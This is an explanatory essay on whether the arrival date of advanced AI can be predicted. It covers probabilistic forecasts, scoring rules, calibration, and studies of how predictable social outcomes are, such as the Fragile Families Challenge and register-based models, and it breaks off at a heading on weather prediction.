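# Can the arrival date of advanced AI be predicted at all?

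## What it means for a date to be predictable

Companies, research groups and panels of forecasters publish estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most or all tasks at or above human level, and its arrival date is the date on which such AI first exists. One sceptical argument is that all of these estimates are guesswork. In some studies of social outcomes, even the best model explains only a few percent of the differences between people, despite rich data. According to the argument, this shows that nobody can predict such outcomes, and the same is true of the arrival of a technology, which also depends on people, institutions and luck, and may be decades away.

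No researcher appears to have published that whole chain. It is a reconstruction that joins parts from computational social science, forecasting research and critics of AI risk estimates. Much depends on the meaning of "predict", which can refer to at least three different achievements.

### A date forecast is a spread of probabilities

A probabilistic forecast, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) define it in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. For an arrival date the outcomes are years, plus the possibility that the thing never arrives. Here is an invented example, from a forecaster writing in 2026:

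| By the end of | Probability that advanced AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2031 | 10% |
| 2035 | 25% |
| 2042 | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% |
| 2085 | 90% |

The median is 2042, meaning the forecaster thinks advanced AI is as likely as not to arrive by then. The 80% interval runs from 2031 to 2085, leaving a 10% chance that it arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. A newspaper would probably shorten this to "AI by 2042", which leaves out most of the forecast. The forecaster gives the year 2042 itself less than a 4% chance, and the interval extends about four times as far after the median as before it.

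Published forecasts often supply only a point or two on such a curve. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put between 35% and 65% on the arrival before 2028 of AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all tasks. They also thought a "superhuman AI researcher" was likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This narrower milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human team and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest cause of the shift was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how fast AI was progressing at the company Anthropic. Forecasters can only use what they know at the time, so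 a revision like this is not a mistake in itself, but it is a reason to treat the numbers as tentative, including the new ones.

Nobody can grade a predicted date without a definition of the event. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post, discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, which ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for something like advanced AI.) Lee compares this with the forecast of the expert panel LEAP, which defines AGI as AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050, though the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, says this figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Some of the 23-year gap between the two dates is surely disagreement about AI, but no one can tell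 how much is disagreement about the meaning of "AGI" while the *State of AI Report* leaves it undefined.

### Three senses of "predictable"

In the weakest sense, a date is predictable if forecasts of it do better than a baseline, meaning a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". A forecast that scores better than the baseline on the same questions has skill. Choosing a suitable baseline for an arrival date is itself hard. In a second sense, a date is predictable if forecasters can be calibrated about it: events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and their 80% intervals contain the true value about 80% of the time. In a third, practical sense, a date is predictable if the forecast is precise enough to act on.

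The meteorologist Allan Murphy made a similar distinction for weather forecasts in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). He separated quality, the match between forecasts and what happened, from value, the benefit that decision makers get. Skill and calibration both belong to quality. His third kind of goodness was consistency, the match between what forecasters announce and what they believe, which matters below for the design of scores.

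A forecast can show skill, meaning that it beats a baseline, without being well calibrated, and it can be well calibrated without being narrow enough to plan around. Tomorrow's sunrise is about as predictable as anything gets, but no forecaster has skill at predicting it if the baseline is the almanac, because nobody can beat the almanac. Suppose a forecaster dates ten technologies and misses by five years on average, where a trend rule misses by fifteen. She has skill, but if she gave each date an interval of plus or minus one year and most outcomes fell outside it, she is badly calibrated. A colleague gives every new technology the same 80% interval, from three to ninety years after work on it begins, because four fifths of past cases fell in that range. He is perfectly calibrated as long as the future resembles the past, but he has no skill over the historical record because his interval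 comes straight from it, and few people could plan around a range that wide.

How precise a forecast needs to be depends on the decision it informs. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy's remark that forecasts have no value of their own and gain it by influencing what their users decide. *Forecast verification*, the online guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, gives a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality and little value. Its opposite example is a model that correctly predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. The model would score poorly by most standard measures but could still be very useful to the person writing the public forecast.

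A forecast of a date can also be useful for one decision and nearly useless for another. Suppose that preparing for advanced AI by 2031 would cost a government 1 unit and spare it a loss of 20 if the technology came by then. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of arrival by 2031 exceeds 1/20, or 5%. The invented forecast above puts that probability at 10%, so the government should prepare, even though the forecast's 80% interval is 54 years wide. The same forecast is almost no help to an investor who has to pick the right year to sell a company.

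### Explained variance on unseen cases

The "few percent" in the sceptical argument is a number called holdout R². Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used it to grade the Fragile Families Challenge, where the best models reached about 0.2 on two outcomes and about 0.05 on the other four. Researchers fit a model on one set of cases, the training data, and then test it on cases it has not met, the holdout data:

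R² = 1 − Σ(outcome − prediction)² / Σ(outcome − training average)²

The sums run over the holdout cases. The numerator is the model's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error from guessing the training average for every case.

Suppose three holdout cases turn out to be 2, 3 and 4, and the training average was 3. Guessing 3 each time gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. A model that predicts 2.8, 3 and 3.2 has squared errors of 0.64, 0 and 0.64, which add up to 1.28. So R² = 1 − 1.28/2 = 0.36, which means the model has removed 36% of the squared error. The model put the three cases in the right order, and its predictions correlate perfectly with the outcomes. Its R² is below 1 only because its predictions stay too close to the average.

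R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average, and it has no lower limit. If the model had predicted 4, 3 and 2, its squared error would have been 8 and its R² −3.

A model with an R² of 0.05 cuts the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) by only about 2.5%, which is too little for most decisions about a particular person. But its R² is above zero, so the model has skill if the result holds up on fresh cases. Calling it "no better than chance" confuses the practical sense of predictability with the weakest one. The R² also doesn't show how much of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that it would remain even with perfect data and the true model.

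### Grading probabilities

Most serious forecasts about AI are probabilities, and judging them requires a scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. The most familiar is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

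The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't, because the forecaster gave that outcome only 30%. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. A 99% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of 4.6. The logarithmic penalty for such a miss grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 100%. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. They add that two such rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

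The gap between forecast and outcome is squared because penalizing the plain gap rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. With the plain gap, announcing 70% carries an expected penalty of 0.42, and announcing 100% lowers it to 0.30. With the squared gap, the expected penalty is 0.21 for announcing 70% and 0.30 for announcing 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when a forecaster's single best announcement is always their true belief. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but counting how often a forecaster landed on the right side of 50% is not. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a count cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of 50%, so 51% and 99% get the same score.

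Both rules extend from yes-or-no questions to dates. If advanced AI arrives in 2038, the forecaster in the first table, who gave that year about 3.6%, gets a logarithmic score of 3.3. A rival who spread the probability evenly over a hundred years gave 2038 a 1% chance and gets a worse score of 4.6. The logarithmic score gives no credit for near misses, but the continuous ranked probability score does. It adds up the Brier scores for "will it have arrived by year x?" over every x. A forecaster who put all the probability on 2042 would be four years off and would score 4.

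A raw score means little until there is something to compare it with. The skill score makes the comparison:

skill score = 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score)

If a forecaster averages 0.18 on the Brier score over a set of questions and the baseline averages 0.24, the skill score is 1 − 0.18/0.24 = 0.25. Zero means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative number means the baseline did better. Comparing forecasts with a baseline matters most for rare events, because anyone who gives 1% to things that happen 1% of the time will average about 0.01 on the Brier score, which looks excellent but takes no insight into which of them will happen.

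Holdout R² is a skill score that uses squared error as its measure and the training average as its baseline. The sceptical argument therefore starts from skill measured against one particular baseline, and the number would have been different with another.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can have a skill score of zero without ever making a false claim. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance. But she gives wet and dry days the same probability, so she has no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

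Boris looks at the sky before he forecasts. He gives a 10% chance of rain on 60 of the days, and it rains on 6 of them. He gives 60% on the other 40, and it rains on 24. He is as well calibrated as Anna, and he also discriminates between days when rain is more likely and days when it is less likely. Clara sorts the days as Boris does, but she gives 0% for the first group and 100% for the second.

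| Forecaster | Announces | Brier score | Skill score against the base rate | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% every day | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Boris | 10% or 60% | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Clara | 0% or 100% | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.79 |

The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen wet day received a higher probability than a randomly chosen dry one, with ties counted as half. Anna's Brier score follows from a general rule, which *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) applies to weather data: always announcing a base rate p earns p(1 − p), here 0.3 × 0.7. Clara knows far more about the weather than Anna does and still scores slightly worse, because overconfidence has eaten up everything that her knowledge was worth. (On the logarithmic score her penalty would be infinite.)

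Clara's forecasts are easy to correct. Someone who knew her past record could read her 0% as 10% and her 100% as 60%, and would then have Boris's forecasts. Relabelling can't improve Anna's forecasts, because she lacks the information to make better ones. The colleague who gave an interval of three to ninety years has the same problem.

The weather example needed a hundred days of forecasts. *Forecast verification* notes that a single probability forecast is hard to verify, and skill scores are unstable in small samples. If advanced AI arrives in 2031, a forecaster who gave that a 10% chance may have been badly wrong, or may have been right about an event that had one chance in ten. Only a record of many forecasts by the same person or method can distinguish the two cases.

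## How little the best models explain of social outcomes

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017, used data from a study that follows thousands of families. When a model is tested on that many families, its score depends far less on luck than the score of a single forecast of when something will happen.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The families all had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers collected data at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed the parents, and later also teachers and the children. They also tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and took notes on homes and neighbourhoods. By the time the children were 9, the researchers had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

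The Challenge's organisers chose six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household was evicted, whether the main caregiver was laid off, and whether that caregiver took part in job training. They released these outcomes for half of the families and held back the rest for testing. Teams could use any method they liked, and 160 submitted valid predictions. All the teams had the same data and faced the same test, so a poor result is hard to blame on one researcher or technique.

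The best models reached an R² of only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and near 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%. These figures are also slightly too high, because the organisers picked the best of 160 entries using the same cases on which they reported its score.

An ordinary regression on four variables did nearly as well as the best entries, which could draw on thousands more variables and modern machine learning. It also beat many of the other entries. The four variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the time of the birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) when the child was 9.

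When an outcome is rare, a model with an R² of 0.05 can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the Challenge's R² values for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare because the outcomes differ in frequency. In the training data, 6% of families had an eviction, 21% had a layoff and 23% had job training. Suppose a model accurately puts a tenth of families at a 22% risk of eviction and the rest at about 4%. Its R² is only 0.05, but a housing charity could use it to find a group with five times the risk of the rest. The model is still bad at predicting which families will be evicted, since nearly four in five of those in the high-risk group will keep their homes.

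For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were also closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The teams did well on many of the same families and badly on the same few, mostly children with unusually high or low grades and families in which an eviction or a layoff did happen. Combining the submissions did not substantially improve the predictions. If the techniques were at fault, different techniques should have made different mistakes, and averaging would have cancelled some of the error. The limit more likely lies in something all the teams shared, such as the variables, the number of families or the outcomes themselves. The agreement between teams cannot show which, so it does not settle whether the outcomes are unpredictable.

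The task was also easier than real forecasting, as the organisers note, because teams could learn from the age-15 outcomes of about 2,000 other families who had lived through the same years. If a recession had changed the link between childhood circumstances and later hardship, the training data would already have reflected this. Someone forecasting when the children were nine would have had none of those outcomes and would have had to assume that older patterns still held.

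Salganik and colleagues limit their conclusions to six outcomes, one set of variables, one study and one group of families. They expect predictability to vary with the outcome, the population, the data source and the time between predictors and outcome. The organisers withheld genetic and geographic data from the teams to protect privacy, and all the outcomes were self-reported.

The organisers also leave open what the result means for social science, in which researchers had published more than 750 journal articles based on the same study. Researchers may understand these lives less well than they thought, or understanding may not require predicting individual outcomes. For example, a sociologist can describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to predict anyone's wealth. The existing understanding may also be correct but lack a theory of why such outcomes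 are hard to predict.

### Interviews with the families

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families and held 114 interviews. They focused on grades, which run from 1.00 to 4.00, and picked many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction, along with some whose grades it had predicted well. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

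Some of the errors came from events after age 9, when the collection of predictors stopped. Bella had married parents with steady jobs and a happy childhood. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Charles did well at an online school except in the one term that counted for the study, when he worked in the basement and often played video games instead. The model predicted a GPA of 3.15 and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered. No questionnaire at age 9 could have recorded either event, so both lay outside the information set, which is everything a forecaster has to go on when making the forecast.

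In other cases the relevant facts existed by age 9, but the survey missed them or recorded them crudely. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents provided an address in a better school district. The survey had not measured this support network. Lola reported a grade average of 3.75, while the model had predicted 3.04. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's grades averaged 1.25, while the model had predicted 2.71.

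These are explanations after the fact, and other children lose a parent without leaving school. Interviews with forty families, many of them chosen because the predictions for them were far off, can show what kinds of error occur but not how much of the total error each kind accounts for. The important facts tended to be particular to one child, such as a landlord who built a home gym for a boy who loved fitness. The interviews did not reveal a few missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

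Lundberg and colleagues combine the cases with a general rule about prediction error. Take all the children who gave identical answers to every question. A model must make the same prediction for each of them, so the best it can do is to predict their average outcome. The expected squared error then has two parts:

expected squared error = variance within such groups + squared error in estimating the group averages

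Suppose three children have identical answers and grades of 2, 3 and 4. Their average is 3 and the variance around it is 0.67. A model that predicts 2.8 for all three misses the average by 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 and brings its mean squared error to 0.71. A better algorithm could remove the 0.04, but only new information about the children could reduce the 0.67.

They call the variance within groups "irreducible error", meaning error that can't be reduced with that particular set of questions. Better questions could still shrink it, and might have removed the error in the cases of Lola and Hennessey.

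Collecting data on more families therefore improves the estimates of group averages but doesn't reduce the variance within groups. Asking each family more questions reduces that variance, but it also splits the families into smaller groups, whose averages are harder to estimate. Even with the 12,942 variables cut to 1,000, a model limited to their separate and pairwise effects would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from the grades of 2,121 children.

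Lundberg and colleagues expect that life outcomes in long-running surveys will usually be hard to predict. They allow for exceptions when the time horizon is very short, or when a few variables contain most of the relevant information, such as when an outcome's past value predicts its future value well. National trends seem likely to be such an exception.

### Forecasts of national trends

A trend is an average over many people, so the individual luck that upset the predictions for Bella and Charles largely cancels out, but shocks that hit everyone at once remain. In this respect, forecasting a trend is more like forecasting a technology, which also has a single shared history, than like predicting one person's life.

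*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested how well social scientists could forecast twelve monthly series for the United States. The series covered life satisfaction, positive and negative feeling on social media, support for each main party, political polarization, and several measures of racial and gender bias. In a tournament that opened in May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast the next twelve months. In a second tournament, in November 2020, 120 teams received six more months of data and forecast the six months to April 2021.

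The organisers compared the forecasts with three simple rules: the historical average, a random walk that moved from recent values by typical past changes, and a straight line extended from past data. In May, the teams' forecasts were significantly better than all three rules in only one of the twelve series, explicit bias about gender and careers. In November, they were significantly better than all three in five series, all measures of racial or gender bias. For polarization in November, the straight line had only about half the social scientists' error.

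In May, the organisers also asked 802 members of the public to forecast the same series. Overall, the scientists and the public did not differ significantly in accuracy. The scientists were significantly more accurate in four series, but the evidence for a difference was strong in only one of them, life satisfaction.

Beating three rules at once is a demanding test, since nobody knew in advance which rule would do best on which series. The scientists beat the average of the three rules in three series in May and in seven in November. That is evidence of some skill, but not much for people with professional training. Even among only the top five teams in each series, a straight line was more accurate about half the time.

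The forecasts covered the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and social scientists might do better in calmer times. Forecasts normally get less accurate the further ahead they are, but those made in May 2020 had larger errors for the first six months than for the last six. Several series jumped when the pandemic began and then drifted back towards their old levels, while the forecasters had kept their predictions close to the latest figures they had. The extra data available in November helped the teams that entered both tournaments, whose average error for the same six months was about a fifth lower in the later forecasts.

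Forecasts that used past data were more accurate than forecasts from theory or intuition alone, and simple statistical models were more accurate than complex ones. Teams did better if a member had published on the topic or had competed in forecasting tournaments before, though these effects were small. Teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

All of these series had years of monthly measurements, and no forecast extended more than a year ahead. Even under these fairly favorable conditions, simple extrapolation was hard to beat.

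### National registers and sequence models

One objection to the Fragile Families Challenge is that it had too few families and used the wrong kind of model. Some countries keep registers, which are administrative records of work, income, education and health for the entire population. Researchers can now feed these records to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and so take account of the order of events in a person's life.

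In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) did this with Danish records from 2008 to 2015. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a text in which each hospital visit or salary payment is a sentence. They presented its results as a correction to the Challenge's pessimism. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing language model on life histories from a long-running German survey. The largest test of whether such methods help is PreFer, a Dutch competition described in *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026). In it, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

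| Study | What the model predicted | People | Best result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savcisens and colleagues | Death within four years | 2.3 million Danes in mid-life | Correlation score of 0.41 | 11% lower for the best of several older methods |
| Liu and colleagues | Type of the next life event | About 65,000 in a German survey | 61.6% correct | 58.2% for decision trees |
| Liu and colleagues | Type of the next event and the person's age at it | The same | 35.3% correct | 15.0% for decision trees |
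| Sivak and colleagues | A new child within three years, from registers | 5.9 million Dutch residents aged 18–45 | F1 of 0.59 | 0.19 for a few demographic facts |
| Sivak and colleagues | A new child within three years, from a survey | 1,382 people aged 18–45 | F1 of 0.76 | 0.64 for stated intentions alone |

The scores in the table are on different scales. The correlation score for deaths is a version of the Matthews coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. F1 combines the share of actual births that the model predicted with the share of predicted births that happened. The best register model in the Dutch competition correctly predicted 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. For the best survey model, these figures were 66% and 91%.

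The Dutch results can be roughly converted to R² for comparison with the Challenge. The conversion replaces each "yes" or "no" prediction with the share of people given that prediction who had the outcome, then computes R² from those probabilities. With the published rates, R² is about 0.27 for the register model and about 0.5 for the survey model. For life2vec it is about 0.17, but that figure is less certain because the model's score includes a correction for people whose fate is unknown and depends on how common deaths were in the test.

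The Dutch figures are well above 0.05, so social outcomes in general are not limited to "a few percent" predictability. But the figures do not show that accuracy on any given outcome has risen since the Challenge. Births are a different outcome from grades or evictions, the horizon was three years instead of the Challenge's six, and age alone rules many births in or out. A fair test of progress would run old and new methods on the same outcome and the same people.

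In the Dutch competition, the newer methods did no better than a much older one. On the register data, a version of life2vec and a language model trained on Dutch life histories both reached an F1 of 0.57, while an ensemble of decision trees reached 0.59. As in the Challenge, different approaches missed the same people. All five of the best register models failed to identify the same 21% of those who had a child.

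Training the register models on more than about 100,000 of the four million people available brought only marginal gains. The register models also did not beat the survey models. Their F1 scores were lower partly because births were more common in the survey sample, but when Sivak and colleagues tested the best model of each kind on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error.

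The survey's advantage came largely from one question, which asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used this answer alone reached an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. The registers cover a person's job, home, income and relatives over decades, but not their plans. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who had both predictions, so each source held some information that the other lacked. *Large language models predict cognition and education* gives another example of a small but informative source. In a sample of people born in Britain in 1958, language models working from essays predicted cognition and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better.

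The best models in the Dutch study had about three times the F1 of a baseline that used age, sex, existing children, partnership and education, but that baseline was easy to beat. It predicted a birth only when it put the probability above 50%, while several teams adjusted their threshold to maximize F1. In the register sample, 15% of people had a child, so predicting a birth for everybody gives an F1 of 0.26, higher than the baseline's 0.19. Stated intentions are the more informative baseline, and the best survey model's F1 was only 19% higher than theirs.

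Life2vec outperformed its rivals, including actuarial life tables, logistic regression and other neural networks. Savcisens and colleagues examined five of its errors, people who died although the model had placed them among those most likely to survive. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. They also had life2vec predict how 9,794 Danes answered four items from a personality questionnaire. It scored higher than a simpler neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant on only two.

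The German results show the clearest gain, which is in predicting timing. Liu and colleagues' model was only slightly better than decision trees at predicting the next event in a person's life, but more than twice as good at predicting both the event and the age at which it came. Part of this success reflects fixed sequences, such as the end of military service following its start. When the researchers gave the model a future event and had it predict the date, it was off by 4.2 years on average. They report no baseline for that task, though the typical age at each event would have been an obvious one. The model also had the considerable advantage of being told that the event would happen.

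Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score any model could have reached in the Dutch competition. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions, and chance in conception, the survival of pregnancies and contraceptive failure. A model with all the relevant facts about these simulated people reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births come from contraceptive failure. Measured in F1, this kind of chance accounts for between a quarter and three fifths of the best survey model's shortfall from a perfect score, and between a tenth and three tenths of the register model's. The simulation left out luck in work, health and relationships, which would lower the best possible score further. Sivak and Stulp (2026) suggest in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*,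 a shorter account of the competition, that the modest accuracy may reflect "the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". That may be right, but most of the register model's shortfall could equally come from information that the registers do not hold.

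## From a weak best model to an unpredictable phenomenon

A low R² describes the models that people have built so far. The sceptical argument needs a conclusion about the phenomenon itself, and it gets there in four steps:

1. The best available model explains only a small share of the variance.
2. That model is close to the best possible one.
3. So most of its error is irreducible: no data or model could remove it.
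4. So nobody can usefully predict the phenomenon.

The argument starts from the observation that even the best model predicts poorly. This is plainly correct for evictions and layoffs in the Fragile Families Challenge, though other outcomes have proved more predictable. But the observation covers only models that people have tried, and it is much harder to establish how well the best possible model would perform.

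### Skill and luck on Twitter

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to find out how much of success is unpredictable in principle. They treat success as a mixture of skill and luck. Skill covers all the stable properties of a person or product, such as quality and appeal. Luck covers the randomness that has nothing to do with those properties. F is the share of the variance in success that is left when skill is held equal:

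F = average variance of success among cases of equal skill / variance of success among all cases = 1 − R²

The R² here is that of an ideal model given everyone's exact skill. Suppose three good songs sell 6, 8 and 10 thousand copies, and three poor ones sell 2, 4 and 6 thousand. The squared deviations from the overall average of 6 add up to 40, and those from the two separate averages, 8 and 4, add up to 16. So F = 16/40 = 0.4, and even someone who knew the quality of every song could not achieve an R² above 0.6.

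Nobody can observe skill directly, so Martin and colleagues approximated it with a large dataset. They took 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, and predicted how many retweets each would get. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last, using only information available before each tweet was posted.

The content of a tweet was almost useless for predicting its success. Even with the past success of the same link added, R² stayed well below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought it to nearly 0.2. Adding the user's own past success raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets on which the researchers had complete information. Further variables hardly helped. The average number of retweets for a user's previous 200 tweets alone predicted success almost as well as all the variables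 together.

Martin and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining variance probably comes from randomness in the process. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Extra variables may add nothing only because they repeat information already contained in past success, and an unrecorded variable, such as which influential followers happened to be online, could still matter. An earlier model by Bakshy and colleagues reached an R² of about 0.34 on a different set of tweets, which would have been too low as an estimate of the highest R² possible.

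The researchers then built an artificial Twitter with 7 million users to study the ceiling itself. A product starts with one user, who passes it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. Each neighbour who receives it does the same, until a round reaches nobody new. The product's appeal is the average number of further users each user passes it on to. The researchers ran 8 billion cascades, 1,000 for each combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of appeal. Each set of 1,000 began identically, so any differences within it were due to luck.

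| What the forecaster knows | How products differ | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|---|
| The starting user and the exact appeal | Not at all | 0.93 |
| The starting user and the exact appeal | Appeal varies by 15% | 0.60 |
| The starting user and the appeal, with a typical error of 20% | Not at all | 0.8 |
| The starting user and the appeal, with a typical error of 30% | Not at all | Below 0.6 |

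Variation in appeal makes success harder to predict, probably because a few very appealing products produce huge cascades whose size differs enormously from one run to the next. R² uses squared errors, so these few cases dominate the score. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that R² is sensitive to outliers and that another measure might give a different result.

The 0.60 shows that a forecaster can know everything there is to know at the start and still leave 40% of the variance unexplained. But the researchers built that luck into the simulation by making every retweet the toss of a weighted coin. Real people have reasons for retweeting, and a forecaster might learn some of them. The simulation can't show how much of the coin toss stands for real chance and how much for reasons the forecaster doesn't know.

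By contrast, a better estimate of the product's appeal would reverse the drop from 0.8 to below 0.6, so the drop is not evidence of irreducible error. It is still a good reason to expect poor forecasts in practice, where estimates are always rough.

### Error that better information could remove

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, reject the whole attempt to read a ceiling off current results. They split the distance between a prediction and the truth into separate terms. Write f(x | y) for the prediction that a model makes from predictors x after training on outcomes y. Both x and y come in an observed version, with all the flaws of real data, and a true version, which researchers have chosen and measured perfectly. The true function that links predictors to outcome is f*, and ε is pure chance. Then:

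true outcome = f(x observed | y observed)
+ [f(x true | y observed) − f(x observed | y observed)]
+ [f(x true | y true) − f(x true | y observed)]
+ [f*(x true) − f(x true | y true)]
+ ε

Most of the terms cancel, leaving f*(x true) + ε. The value of writing it out is that each bracket stands for a different kind of improvement. Here is an invented example for one child's school grades:

| Term | Contribution |
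|---|---|
| Current prediction | 2.7 |
| Perfect predictors in place of the survey answers | +0.4 |
| Training on correctly measured grades | −0.1 |
| The true function in place of the current model | +0.2 |
| Chance | +0.2 |
| Actual grades | 3.4 |

For a single child, an improvement can move the prediction the wrong way, as the better-measured grades do here. Researchers see only the top and bottom lines. They know that the prediction was 0.7 too low, but not whether chance accounts for 0.2 of that, all of it or none. Averaging over thousands of children gives a reliable figure for the total error, but not for how much of it is due to chance. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know how close a model is to the ceiling. In their view, an outcome is predictable or unpredictable only relative to an information set.

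Yan and Rahal use "irreducible" only for error that would remain after every possible improvement, whereas Lundberg and colleagues include error that better survey questions could remove. This dispute is partly about words, but the sceptical argument depends on confusing the two meanings. Its premise is that nobody could remove the error with one particular survey, and its conclusion is that nobody could remove it at all.

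A film, a voter or a birth has no single level of predictability, because that depends on the information available and the question asked. A film's opening weekend is highly informative about its total box office, as Martin and colleagues note, but a studio deciding whether to make the film doesn't have that figure. Yan and Rahal point out that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now. They also expect the amount of chance to differ between "will this person have a child?" and "when will this person have a child?"

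Yan and Rahal go too far only in treating every ceiling on predictability as unknowable. When someone can rerun a process many times from the same start, as in the Twitter simulation, the spread of the results gives the ceiling directly. A well-tested physical theory can also supply one. For example, physicists have strong grounds for thinking that no extra data would reveal when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Neither method is available for social outcomes, because nobody can raise the same child many times and no social theory is comparably well tested.

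Yan and Rahal's reasoning doesn't support optimists either. They suggest that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future", but if the upper limit on predictability is unknown, it may just as well be low. They accept that chance may play a large part and that some relevant data may be impossible to collect. Researchers can establish a minimum, because any model that holds up on new cases shows that the outcome is at least that predictable. For someone who has to forecast today, error that only unavailable data could remove is as damaging as chance.

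### What agreement between teams can show

The best argument that predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge could not have been much more accurate is that 160 teams produced much the same ones. Garip (2020), in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, offers two possible explanations. The surveys may have missed things essential to some families, or lives may be too idiosyncratic to predict beyond a certain point.

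Agreement alone doesn't show which of these readings is correct. Suppose someone tosses a coin and asks 160 teams for the probability of heads. They will all answer 50% and have the same error, whether the coin is still in the air or has already landed and is hidden under a cup.

Some of the agreement also comes from the low R². Suppose two models each have an R² of 0.05 and their predictions are uncorrelated. If the outcome has a variance of 1 and both models are well calibrated, each model's errors have a variance of 0.95. The covariance between the two sets of errors is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the errors have a correlation of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, even though the models' predictions are uncorrelated. This happens because both models' predictions stay close to the average, so both miss badly on every family that is far from it.

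A better test is to combine the models. In this example, adding up what each model had learned would double the R² to 0.10. In the Challenge, combining the submissions did not substantially improve the predictions. This suggests that the teams had found the same signal, and perhaps most of what current methods could extract from those data. This limit is still a limit on what the data can yield.

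An outcome can be more predictable than it appears when the best models all miss the same cases. In the Dutch competition to predict births, the best models built on register data missed many of the same people, yet a survey that asked about plans for children allowed better predictions. The shared errors reflected the limits of the registers rather than the limits of predicting births.

### The limit of weather prediction

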